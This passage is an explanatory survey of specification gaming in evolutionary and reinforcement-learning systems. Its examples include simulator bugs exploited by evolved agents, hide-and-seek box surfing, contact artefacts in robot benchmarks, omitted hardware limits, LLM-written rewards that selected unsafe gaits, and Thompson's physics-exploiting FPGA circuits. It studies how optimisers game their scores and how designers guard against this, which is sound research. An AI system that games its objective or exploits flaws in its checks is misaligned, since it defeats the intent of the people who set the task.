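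He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. When the force was too large for the computer to store, the number could roll over to zero, as a car's mileage counter does when it runs out of digits. A force of zero counted as no strain, so it earned a perfect score. Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, although floating-point numbers normally overflow to infinity, and rolling over is typical of integers.

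Feldt's score already penalised large forces, but the penalty failed because it used the stored number. A heavier penalty would have failed for the same reason. Lehman and colleagues do not say how he fixed the calculation, but the experience led him to propose using evolution to find software bugs.

In *NERO*, a video game released in 2005, players trained robots that evolved as the game ran. Players were encouraged to put up walls so that the robots would learn to walk around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls and over the top. The wiggle exploited a little-known bug in Torque, the commercial game engine. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots evolved to walk around the walls.

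*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) explains that agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game could surf on boxes because they moved by applying a force to themselves, even off the ground, and could grab a box, which tied the two together. A person standing on a box cannot drive it across a room by pushing on it, because every push on the box comes with an equal push back on the person. In the game, the force on the agent had no equal and opposite force, so an agent could stand on a box, hold it and accelerate both. A more accurate physics engine would not have prevented this, because the engine correctly simulated the physically impossible force it was given.

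Surfing appeared only after 380 million games. The hiders learned to build forts after about 25 million games, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps after another 75 million. Ten million games later, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the field and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies, but the seekers eventually started taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto it and surfing to the fort. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* quotes Baker as saying that the team was "definitely surprised". A tester who watched only the first 100 million games would have had no reason to suspect the rule that allowed surfing.

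OpenAI counted surfing as one of the game's six stages of strategy and left the rule in place. By about 458 million games, the hiders had partly countered surfing by learning to lock every box before building a fort. But their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

The same agents also exploited contact. Packt Hub reported that hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and that seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Energy from overlap might explain the launches, but Packt Hub does not give a cause. OpenAI wrote that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine, and Baker and colleagues called for research into building environments that do not allow such exploits.

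### Checkerboards in structural design

Errors in simulated physics can mislead a search even when nothing moves at speed. In topology optimisation, an engineer gives a program a fixed amount of material and asks for the stiffest layout of a part such as a bracket. The program divides the design area into small squares and assigns an amount of material to each. It estimates the stiffness with the finite element method, which in its simplest form tracks only the corners of the squares and assumes that the edges between them stay straight. These searches often fill whole regions with a checkerboard of solid and empty squares.

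The cause is how the model treats corners. Inside a checkerboard, each corner joins two solid squares that meet diagonally. When a load stretches the sheet evenly, the two squares pull on their shared corner with equal and opposite forces, so the model moves the corner as it would in a solid sheet. Half the squares are solid, so the model gives the checkerboard half the stiffness of a solid sheet in every direction.

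No real layout can do this with half the material. Parallel bars that cover half the area have half the stiffness along their length but almost none across it. A real checkerboard would be far worse than the bars, because squares that touch only at their corners can pivot there, so the sheet would fold up with almost no resistance.

A finer grid does not help, because the search then produces a finer checkerboard. Engineers can add points along the edges of the squares, which lets the edges bend in the model and brings the estimated stiffness closer to reality. They can also average the material in each square with that of its neighbours, so that solid and empty squares can no longer alternate. Averaging does not correct the error, but it stops the search from exploiting it. It also removes very fine details that might have been useful.

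### Contact artefacts in robot benchmarks

Contact errors can also affect robots that have not been trained to exploit them. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this happens in benchmarks, the standard simulated tests researchers use to compare robot policies. The audit covered more than ten models on five benchmarks, using a tool called SimuGuard. In one test, a policy called LingBot-VA put a drinks can into a basket and let go. In one 4-millisecond step, the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, although no part of the robot was touching it. The can flew out of the basket, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

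This is a contact artefact, a simulated collision response that moves an object faster than the real forces could. A video shows the can flying away but not what launched it, because the event falls between two frames. SimuGuard therefore records every physics step and looks for artefacts in three stages:

1. It looks for an object that touched something in the last 40 milliseconds, is moving faster than 0.5 m/s and has changed its velocity by at least 0.35 m/s in one step. Within 240 milliseconds the object must also travel at least 4 cm and either fly free or keep colliding violently with its container.
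2. It compares the object's top speed with the speed it could have reached by falling, √(2gΔz) for a drop of height Δz, and keeps the event only if the object was more than 1.5 times as fast. An object that had dropped 20 cm would have to exceed 3 m/s.
3. It discards the event if the robot was moving the object through something else, such as a basket that the robot had pushed along with bread inside.

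To test whether an artefact decided the result, SimuGuard rebuilds the scene and repeats the recorded motor commands from the first step. The replay matches the original bit for bit. The tool can then change only one setting, 0.1 seconds before the artefact. For the main comparison, Zhou and colleagues limited the speed at which the engine could push the affected object out of an overlap to 1 m/s, and lifted the limit 0.2 seconds after the artefact. The timing matters because changing a setting from the first step also turned some failures without any artefact into successes.

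The artefacts were concentrated in five tasks that involved putting an object into a thin-walled container or stacking bowls. LingBot-VA failed 44 of its 260 attempts at these tasks, and 40 of the failures contained an artefact. With the limit in place, 21 of the 40 became successes. Artefacts also occurred in 19 successful attempts, 10 of which became failures. The limit therefore changed the results of 31 of the 59 affected attempts, but the success rate rose only from 83.1 to 87.3 per cent because the changes partly cancelled out. It changed none of the 133 artefact-free attempts that Zhou and colleagues used as a control.

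A success that becomes a failure on replay does not prove that the artefact helped the policy, because the replay repeats the old commands and the robot cannot adjust them if the can is now in a different place. Some successes were lucky, though, since a can thrown out of the basket sometimes landed back in it. Reinforcement learning in the same simulator could reward ways of releasing the can that make this more likely, although Zhou and colleagues studied only the testing of policies, not their training.

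The scripted demonstrations in the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark failed in the same way, even though the script had the exact position of every object. On the can task, the benchmark skipped 22 scenes because its demonstration had failed in them. The simulator had thrown the can in 16 of these scenes, and 13 of the demonstrations succeeded with the limit. The benchmark had therefore dropped some scenes because of simulator errors before it tested any policy.

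The cause was a false collision detected by PhysX, the Nvidia physics engine that RoboTwin uses. PhysX finds the closest points of two shapes by working with small triangles, but version 5.3.1 ignores triangles below a fixed size, and a triangle with two sides of 1.8 cm can fall below it. As a result, for thin pieces of the basket wall, the engine typically calculated that the can was 21.5 mm deep in the basket when the two pieces being compared were about 15 mm apart. PhysX removes an overlap within one 4-millisecond step, and moving an object 21.5 mm in that time requires a speed of 5.4 m/s.

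Other engines respond to overlaps more gently. In a test with real overlaps, Zhou and colleagues placed the can in the basket in 300 different positions. PhysX threw it out in 91 per cent of them. MuJoCo, which spreads the correction over several steps, threw it out in 5 per cent. Making the can ten times heavier barely changed the PhysX figure, and having the engine do more computation on each step nearly doubled the typical exit speed. The benchmarks showed a similar difference. In the two that run on MuJoCo, only 7 of 700 attempts contained an artefact, and no object moved faster than 1.6 m/s.

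MuJoCo's benchmarks also had overlapping objects. In LIBERO, 650 of the 2,000 stored starting scenes placed objects up to 38 mm inside the floor or the table. The engine pushed them out before the robot began to move, so the scores hardly changed. In RoboLab, another PhysX benchmark, some objects stuck to an open gripper or passed through it. Zhou and colleagues have not yet fixed this error.

A person still needs to check SimuGuard's flags. Five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged clips from the can task physically implausible, and none of 20 difficult unflagged clips. On RoboLab and another benchmark, RoboDojo, fewer than a third of the flags they checked marked real artefacts. The detector compares speeds and does not calculate the work done on an object, so it could miss an error that adds energy slowly.

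The speed limit rescued many attempts, but it is a poor permanent fix. When Zhou and colleagues kept it on for whole attempts and let the policy choose its actions anew, LingBot-VA's success rate on one basket task fell from 90 to 50 per cent. Correcting the triangle threshold worked much better. In new attempts at the five tasks, LingBot-VA succeeded 98 times out of 100, compared with 89 before, and none of the attempts contained an artefact. On 39 other tasks its results barely changed, with 719 successes in 780 attempts compared with 721 in the original engine.

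## Limits of real machines that the specification omits

A simulator can calculate every force correctly and still lead a search to a machine that nobody could build or safely run. Lehman and colleagues describe an example from lens design. Researchers had used a conventional optimisation method to find two families of lens systems, and thought both were probably optimal. Christian Gagné and colleagues then evolved a system that outperformed both by a factor of two. It met all the formal requirements of the problem, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

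The specification set no upper limit on lens thickness, although weight, cost and the size of the instrument limit it in practice. Nothing in the account suggests an error in the optics. A maximum thickness for each lens would rule out the design and might also remove some of its advantage over the earlier designs. Lehman and colleagues do not say how much of that advantage depended on the thick lens.

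Karl Sims's first attempts to evolve walking creatures failed because the creatures could start the simulation tall. Each creature's score was its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, instead of developing the limbs or snakelike movements Sims had hoped for. Some somersaulted to keep moving. If a tower topples while its foot stays in place, its centre moves sideways by about half its height. A 10-metre tower therefore covers about 5 metres and averages 0.5 m/s without using any muscles, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much.

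A real tower would fall in the same way. But the simulator started each creature upright, which gave it energy that a real machine would have to use to stand up. Sims began rewarding movement only after giving this energy time to run out at the start of each simulation.

Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping and had to correct the scoring more than once. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Typical creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some were motionless towers whose centre of gravity started high. Krcah then scored the greatest height reached by the block that had started nearest the ground, so a motionless tower earned nothing. Some creatures now scored almost ten times better with a body made of a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first,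 which swung the foot high into the air as the body turned over.

Scoring creatures by how far their centre of gravity rose above its starting height would have excluded the tower, which does not rise, and the pole, which falls. But a creature could still have scored without jumping by starting folded up and then straightening, so the designers would also have needed to limit the starting posture.

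### Why experts leave limits out

Lehman and colleagues attribute such cases to knowledge that experts hold without stating it. Experts find some solutions so ridiculous that they never think to exclude them. They can easily overlook the omission when they check a score because, like Punch's physicists, they test it on examples that already obey the missing limit. If an optical designer compares ten plausible lens systems, a rule against 20-metre lenses rejects none of them, so omitting it does not change the comparison.

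Marc Schoenauer met the same problem in geophysics, while trying to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. The score, standard in the field, was based on how well the waves lined up. Evolution produced chaotic piles of many-sided rocks that scored very high, but an expert said that nobody with the slightest experience of seismic data could accept them.

Many robot specifications omit limits that roboticists know about, such as motors overheating and gears breaking. A typical physics engine does not calculate motor temperature or gear-tooth fatigue, so an engineer who cares about either has to add it.

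### What a reward for speed does to hardware

Suppose a legged robot earns reward only for forward speed. The reward doesn't penalize effort, so a violent command is better than a gentle one if it makes the robot even slightly faster. As with the braking cart, the best plan often runs the motors at their limits. A policy that issues 50 commands a second can also reverse direction with every command, and if a simulated joint responds instantly, these reversals may slightly improve speed or balance. According to *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026), reinforcement learning tends to exploit such high-frequency signals, which makes policies fail on real robots.

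In *Athena-WBC* (2026), removing the penalties that encourage smooth movement helped a simulated humanoid follow its target motions better but made its commands more jittery. The high-frequency share of those commands was 0.063, compared with 0.009 when the penalties were kept.

Rapid reversals shorten the life of gears because each heavy load adds to the fatigue in the metal. *MOBIUS* (2025), which describes a two-legged climbing robot, estimates that the robot's gears would last about 280,000 cycles at the peak torque of walking, or 78 hours at one cycle per second. If jitter produced the same torque 25 times a second, they would last about three hours.

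In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques* (2025), Kang, Kim and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do a front flip. In early tests on the real robot, impacts overloaded a gear and broke it, so the team added a penalty on the load that impacts transmit through the joints.

A motor heats up even when its torque averages to zero. Torque is proportional to current, but the heat produced in the motor's coils grows with the square of the current. A joint that switches between 10 N·m in one direction and 10 N·m in the other produces no torque on average, yet its coils heat as much as if it held 10 N·m continuously.

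A robot can lose its balance when a motor cannot deliver the torque that the policy requires. Real motors produce less torque at high speed, and Kang and colleagues trained one policy in a simulator without this limit. The robot completed a flip there, but once they added the limit, it landed before completing the rotation. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) compares two methods of teaching a humanoid to stand up, the earlier of which ignored torque and control limits. The earlier method had a similar success rate in simulation, but its movements were too unstable to try safely on the real robot.

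### Reward terms as written-down limits

Designers usually account for each limit by adding a penalty to the reward. *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives the full reward for an 89 cm, 15 kg walking robot that Disney modelled on its animated snowman. Much of the reward measures how closely the robot follows an animator's movements, but eight terms deal mainly with the machine itself. In the table, a is the command to the joints at a given time step.

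| Term | What increases the penalty | Physical limit behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint torque | The squares of the torques | Motors heat up and gears carry limited loads |
| Joint acceleration | The squares of the accelerations | Abrupt movements shake and strain the mechanism |
| Action rate | ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₁‖², the change since the last command | Motors need time to respond, and reversals cause wear |
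| Action acceleration | ‖aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂‖², a change in that change | The same limits, for sudden jerks |
| Joint limits | Moving towards the end of a joint's range too fast for the distance left | Joints have mechanical stops |
| Foot collision | Any contact between the two feet | Solid parts get in each other's way |
| Neck temperature | Heating too fast for the margin left | Small motors hold up a heavy head inside a costume |
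| Foot impact | The square of a sudden change in a foot's vertical speed | Hard steps are noisy and jolt the leg |

Many walking controllers also penalise foot slip, the horizontal speed of a foot while it touches the ground. This term accounts for friction on a real robot, where sliding wears down the sole, as it did on the Open Ant, and grip changes with dust and moisture. A simulated foot can slide for hours over a floor with constant friction. Olaf's reward has no slip term, although its terms for copying the animation's speed and foot contacts may discourage some slipping.

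The temperature term limits how fast a motor may warm up:

rate of heating ≤ γ_T × (maximum temperature − present temperature).

If γ_T were 0.05 per second, a motor 20 °C below its maximum temperature could warm by at most 1 °C per second, a motor 2 °C below it could warm by at most 0.1 °C per second, and a motor at the maximum could not warm any further. Müller and colleagues added this term because the neck motors had often overheated in early experiments.

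Müller and colleagues capped the impact term. Without a cap, a false jump in speed in the simulator, like the one that launched the drinks can, could have made the penalty huge and disrupted learning.

The weight on each penalty works like the Lagrange multiplier λ, setting how much reward the policy loses per unit of a physical quantity. A policy can still exceed the limit if it gains enough reward by doing so, which is why some engineers use hard constraints instead. Kang and colleagues noticed this problem with landings. An impact is so brief that its penalty may add little to the total, and a policy can earn more reward overall by landing hard after a better flip. They ended the simulated trial after a severe overload half of the time, so that the policy also lost its later rewards.

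A single reward term, such as a penalty on torque, can stand for several limits, because lower torque means less heat, less strain on the gears and longer battery life. This may help explain why rewards with fewer terms can work. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) notes that rewards for humanoids have often had more than 20 terms, and describes policies trained with fewer than ten that worked on real robots.

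### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write these terms if it knows which limits matter. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, tested this with GPT-4 on the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot that was supposed to run at 2 m/s. They built on an earlier method called Eureka, which works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 reads the task and the simulator's code, and writes several reward functions.
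2. Reinforcement learning trains a policy with each reward function.
3. A program scores how well each policy does the task in simulation.
4. GPT-4 receives the scores and training records and writes improved versions of the best reward function.

This loop selects reward functions as well as policies. A policy can often score higher in simulation by overworking the motors, so the loop tends to select reward functions without safety terms. Ma and colleagues added a safety instruction to the prompt. In it, they explained that the policy would run on a real robot and asked for steady movement, a level torso about 34 cm above the ground and legs that moved smoothly within their joint limits.

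| Prompt | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| With safety instruction | 1.70 m/s | 1.21 m/s |
| Without safety instruction | 1.83 m/s | 0 m/s |

Without a safety prompt, GPT-4 wrote a reward that penalized abrupt commands and body rotation, but nothing in it prevented the simulated robot from running with three feet and a hip dragging on the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

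The reward written with the instruction multiplied five factors: speed, torso height, level posture, joint limits and smoothness. A joint outside its range therefore reduced the whole reward to zero. If the factors had been added instead, the robot could have made up for bad posture by running closer to the target speed.

The height of 34 cm came from the researchers, so the specification still depended on their knowledge, though they wrote it in plain English instead of code. In a second task, a robot balancing on a yoga ball, the prompt told GPT-4 to penalise actions that "may burn out the motors". The running reward, however, contained no term for torque or heat. The real track was only 5 metres long, and a robot at 1.21 m/s covers it in about four seconds, so the test could not show whether the gait would eventually overheat a motor.

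DrEureka also had GPT-4 choose the settings for domain randomisation, which means training across many simulators with randomly varied physics. The resulting policies averaged 1.66 m/s on the real robot, compared with 1.32 m/s for a reward and settings designed by people. But GPT-4 needed information about which physical values the first policy could handle. When Ma and colleagues withheld it, 15 of 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many triggered the robot's motor protection.

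Newer systems use a second model to check videos of the trained policies. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write rewards and Gemini 3.1 Pro to look for faults in the videos. They were concerned about gaits much like the one in DrEureka, in which a robot told to trot pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs. On a simulated trot, ROOT scored 86.8 per cent on a measure that combined survival, speed, foot timing and smoothness, compared with 79.6 per cent for Eureka with the same language model. They also ran a trotting policy on a real robot. The combined measure does not include heat or wear, and an ordinary video would not show a hot motor.

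Video judges also make mistakes about things they can see. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark that tested 13 of them on whether a robot had handled an object successfully. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes a way to check a machine-written reward without risking hardware. People operated a real robot remotely, and the researchers tested whether the reward ranked successful attempts above failed ones. The reward scored about 96.5 per cent on average. But operators normally avoid movements that would damage a robot, so their recordings are weak evidence of whether the reward would stop a policy from making them.

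An AI agent can also reuse limits that people have already written down. The agent in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) copied reward terms from public code and tuned them for a four-legged robot. An agent that does this doesn't have to rediscover known limits, but it is likely to omit any that the code leaves out.

### Heat over longer runs

Heat is especially easy to omit because motors often warm up over a much longer period than an agent's objective covers. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent's effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps its objective counts, is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 steps, or two seconds at 50 steps a second. Motors can take tens of minutes to reach their final temperature.

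In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) calculate that an extra 10 watts of heat in a motor of the Unitree Go2, another four-legged robot, raises the motor's temperature by only half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually by about 20 degrees. A reward based on the present temperature therefore hardly distinguishes a gait that will overheat the motor from one that will not.

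Earlier researchers gave the policy temperature readings and penalised heating near the limit, much as Müller and colleagues did. Ségas and colleagues report that one such policy carried 3 kg on a Unitree A1 for 27 minutes, compared with 7 minutes without the thermal reward. But *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) acknowledges that the robot walked cautiously even when its motors were cool, which made it worse on steep slopes and stairs. A follow-up, *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026), adds a second policy that adjusts the first one's movements according to motor temperature.

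Ségas and colleagues instead penalise the temperature that each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking in the same way. They measured how heat flows between the robot's 12 motors, its body and the air, and built a model that can predict these final temperatures in microseconds from recent torques and joint speeds. The prediction responds to a change of gait within one stride. The penalty concentrates on the hottest motors because the robot shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C.

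The robot then walked at 1 m/s with a 5 kg load. With an ordinary learned policy, it overheated after 19 minutes and 1.1 km. With the heat-aware policy, it walked for 174 minutes and 10 km, until the battery ran out, even though the room was 4 °C warmer. The heat-aware policy kept the legs straighter, which reduced the torque needed to hold up the load.

The ordinary policy's reward already penalised mechanical power and its uneven distribution between joints, but this did not prevent overheating. In simulation with the same load, a stronger penalty on squared torque lowered the predicted temperature of the hottest motor from 131 to 80 °C. This was the strongest torque penalty with which policies still learned to walk on every type of terrain. The heat-aware reward lowered the temperature to 72 °C, but the resulting policy followed speed commands on stairs 18 to 19 per cent less accurately.

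The new reward uses a heat model that includes cooling by moving air, so a robot could have exploited it by walking faster than ordered to lower its predicted temperature. To prevent this reward hacking, Ségas and colleagues calculated the cooling from the commanded speed instead of the actual speed.

Humanoids can reach a thermal limit much sooner when they run. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato et al., 2026) describes a Unitree G1 that the team entered in the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. In early runs, the robot's protection system stopped the motors after about 50 metres and the robot fell. The team thought the heating was too difficult to simulate, so they left temperature out of the reward and penalised squared torque at the hip, where the motors got hottest. They also fitted plates to carry heat away and wrote a program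 that slowed the robot when the electronics driving a motor reached 120 °C, ten degrees below the cut-off.

In the 100-metre race, these electronics warmed from 52 to 120 °C in 22 seconds, and the program began to slow the robot just before the finish. In the 1,500-metre race, at a lower speed setting, they peaked at 119 °C near the end of a run of almost eight minutes. The robot was the last of seven finishers, and the other 28 entrants did not finish.

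## Using physical effects the designer did not consider

Testing candidates on real hardware exposes them to limits that a simulator might leave out, such as motor heat, but also to effects that can help them score well. A search can come to depend on such an effect even if the designer never thought of it.

Electronic circuits give the clearest examples, because a computer can rewire some chips and test thousands of candidate circuits a day. The parts of a digital chip are groups of transistors whose voltages vary continuously, depend on temperature and can disturb neighbouring parts. Engineers follow design rules that stop these effects from changing the result, so they can normally design the chip as if its parts dealt only in zeros and ones. An evolutionary algorithm that has no such rules, and tests every candidate on the chip itself, can use any of these effects.

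### A tone detector without a clock

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes an experiment of this kind that Adrian Thompson ran at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts during one and at 0 volts during the other.

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose internal connections a computer can rewrite. He used a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 4,096 cells. Each cell could take signals from its four neighbours, combine them by a simple logical rule such as AND, and pass signals on. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, set all the rules and connections. No setting could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any string.

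An ordinary circuit would compare the tone with a clock, or with the time a capacitor takes to charge through a resistor. Thompson supplied neither, and many people thought the task was impossible without them. Each cell passed on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a signal could pass once through all 100 cells in less than half a microsecond. The input was a square wave, which stays high for 50 microseconds per cycle at 10 kHz and 500 microseconds at 1 kHz. The circuit had to distinguish these durations using parts that react thousands of times faster.

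The search ran as follows:

1. The computer generated 50 random strings.
2. It loaded each string onto the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. An instrument called an integrator added up the output voltage during each burst.
3. It scored each string by how much the output differed between the two tones.
4. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 by mixing parts of high-scoring strings and flipping an average of 2.7 bits in each, and returned to step 2.

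The score was proportional to

|k₁ΣI₁ − k₂ΣI₁₀|,

where ΣI₁ is the sum of the five integrator readings for the 1 kHz bursts and ΣI₁₀ is the sum for the 10 kHz bursts. The constants k₁ and k₂ corrected a small fault in the measurement. A circuit that simply joins the input to the output spends half its time at 5 volts whichever tone is playing, so it should score zero. But the integrator read about 0.7 per cent more for the slow tone than for the fast one. When Thompson left out the correction, this false difference was enough to trap the search at circuits that did nothing but copy their input.

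The best of the first 50 circuits gave a constant 5 volts and scored above zero only because of noise. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. At generation 2,550, it produced waveforms that Thompson says would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer", with rapid changes that no logical rule would predict. The output looked perfect on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, and the last rare spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. Thompson stopped at generation 5,000, after 250,000 tests of five seconds each. The whole experiment took two to three weeks.

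### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the final circuit used. He traced the wiring and found that only about half of the circuit had any path to the output. He then had a program pick cells at random, fix each one's output at 0 or 1, and keep the change if the score did not fall. Some cells had effects too small for this test to detect, so he also watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for stray pulses.

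This left 32 cells that he could not fix without making the circuit worse, and some of them had no path to the output. Fixing one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner caused only occasional stray pulses or a slight delay. Another cell's output also went nowhere, although two active signals passed through the cell on their way to others. Fixing that output severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells acted on their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, in which a changing voltage or current in one wire disturbs another.

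Later analysis traced the unconnected cells' influence to small changes in the timing of signals that passed through or beside them. It also made it harder to explain how the circuit measured time. Whenever the input went high, the whole circuit settled within tens of nanoseconds and then showed no detectable activity. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling again, the output correctly reflected how long the input had been high. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), give parasitic capacitance as a possible but unconfirmed explanation. Charge stored unintentionally between neighbouring conductors might slowly build up or drain while the input is high.

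A circuit that times its input by the natural behaviour of its components should be sensitive to temperature, because temperature changes resistance, capacitance and delay. The chip's case stayed within 5 °C of 31.2 °C during the experiment, and the finished circuit worked perfectly over that range. At 31.2 °C it also classified other tones, treating those above 4.5 kHz as the high tone and those below 1.6 kHz as the low one.

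Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. The circuit was still right most of the time, but when hot its output at times dropped briefly to 0 volts during the high tone, and when cold it rose briefly to 5 volts during the low one.

Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7 per cent of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, about seven hours of testing, the population had a perfect circuit for the new region. When he moved this population back to the old region, its best circuit got worse, but again another member worked perfectly.

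### Retellings and replications

The experiment became famous, and popular accounts make it stranger than it was. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) tells the story well but differs from the original paper on several points. Lehman and colleagues also retell it, but they give too strict a limit on the temperatures at which the circuit worked.

| Retelling | Thompson's paper |
|---|---|
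| The circuit used 37 cells (Damn Interesting) | It used 32 |
| Disabling any one of five unconnected cells ended its ability to tell the tones apart (Damn Interesting) | One unconnected cell was vital, but those in the top-left corner had a small effect |
| The unconnected cells most likely acted through magnetic flux (Damn Interesting) | The power supply or electromagnetic coupling might explain their effect |
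| It worked only at the laboratory's temperature (Lehman and colleagues) | It worked perfectly over a 10 °C range and imperfectly outside it |
| It was unreliable on other chips of the same type (Damn Interesting) | Thompson suspected this, but moved the circuit only within one chip |

The claim about other chips was broadly right. In later tests, the circuit performed worse on a nominally identical chip, although many people retell this as a complete failure.

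For years, Thompson's experiment was hard to repeat. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) explains that the manufacturer, Xilinx, discontinued his chip soon after his work. Other manufacturers kept secret how the bits in their chips' configuration files controlled the cells, so an algorithm could not safely edit them. In 2015 researchers showed that they had worked out the format for a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes repeating Thompson's experiment on this chip and evolving a working tone detector, with a set-up that could reconfigure the chip over 130 times as often as previous approaches. The result shows that the method did not depend on a peculiarity of the Xilinx design.

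*Evolution in Materio* describes a version of Thompson's experiment that used a physical material instead of an FPGA. The researchers wanted a low output at 100 Hz and a high one at 5 kHz, and scored each candidate by the percentage of samples on the correct side of 0.1 volts. Some attempts failed, but at least one produced a working detector. Thompson's early attempts had failed with a similar score, which checked only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold. He thought they failed because the score gave no credit for very small improvements.

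Whitley and colleagues also measured how much chips of the same model differ. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, a ring of cells that pass a signal round, and loaded it onto four iCE40 chips in the same room. It ran at between 9.37 and 9.91 MHz, a spread of about 6 per cent. If chips differed only in overall speed, and by no more than this, Thompson's detector should still have worked on a second chip. Its lower switching point would have moved from 1.6 kHz to about 1.5 or 1.7 kHz, still well above the 1 kHz tone. Its worse performance on a second chip therefore suggests that the circuit relied on finer details than speed, though Thompson used a different model of chip from the iCE40, which may have varied more.

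They then evolved their own oscillator. Its score was 1/|f − n|, where f was the target number of pulses per second and n was the number a microcontroller counted in one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score, but its output stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals. The count varied by as much as 100 pulses between measurements. The score did not depend on how evenly the pulses were spaced, so an irregular signal could score as high as a regular one.

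### The radio

Bird and Layzell describe an earlier attempt by Layzell to evolve an oscillator, in which he rewarded steadiness as well as frequency. He wanted a circuit that produced a steady 25 kHz signal without capacitors, because large capacitors are expensive to connect to a chip. He built an "evolvable motherboard" with about 1,500 electronic switches that could join ten transistors in almost any arrangement. A computer could set all the switches in under a thousandth of a second.

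A random network of transistors almost never oscillates. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and size of an oscillation, the search had nothing to build on, so he added a reward for any output at all, even noise. The fitness became

a + k(f_min/f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|)

for signals above 60 Hz, and just a for anything slower. Here a is the average size of the output and f is its average frequency over 20 samples, taken across 2 milliseconds. f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples, so their ratio is 1 for a perfectly steady signal. The constant k converts frequency to volts, with 25 kHz equal to 3 volts.

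Ten of the 20 runs succeeded, producing circuits that came within 1 per cent of the target frequency with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell describe these as the first oscillators evolved on hardware to reach their target. Other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were only 10 to 50 millivolts and their frequency jumped about. These circuits were picking up radio waves from computers in the laboratory and amplifying them, rather than oscillating.

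The term a rewarded this from the start, because it gave a higher score for a larger output, whatever the source. An amplifier that picked up a stray signal would score higher than one with nothing to amplify. The second term could add much more. A signal that stayed at 25 kHz for 2 milliseconds would add 3 to the score, and a steady one at 20 kHz would add 2.4. If a was also in volts, a 50-millivolt signal added only 0.05 through the first term, so most of a high score must have come from the second. A radio signal that wandered over a longer period could look steady for 2 milliseconds, and the second term did not depend on the signal's source either.

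Layzell had considered interference from the British mains, and he set the 60 Hz limit so that the circuits could not score by picking up its 50 Hz hum. Computers emit at much higher frequencies, so the limit did not exclude their signals. Scoring signals below 100 millivolts as zero would have excluded the radio circuits, but it would also have removed the reward for small signals that got the search started.

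A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, because a faint signal would otherwise drain away. The copper tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial, and an open switch had a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. The experimenters confirmed the circuits' sensitivity by holding a hand near the board. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, this made the output voltage rise and stay high until the person touched something earthed or moved away.

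### An oscilloscope and a soldering iron

In Layzell's earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected to them. The oscilloscope linked the circuit to 0 volts through a resistance of 10 million ohms, and the circuits had evolved to need the tiny current that flowed through it. Layzell checked this explanation by adding such a resistor to a simulation of the circuit, and the simulated circuit worked too.

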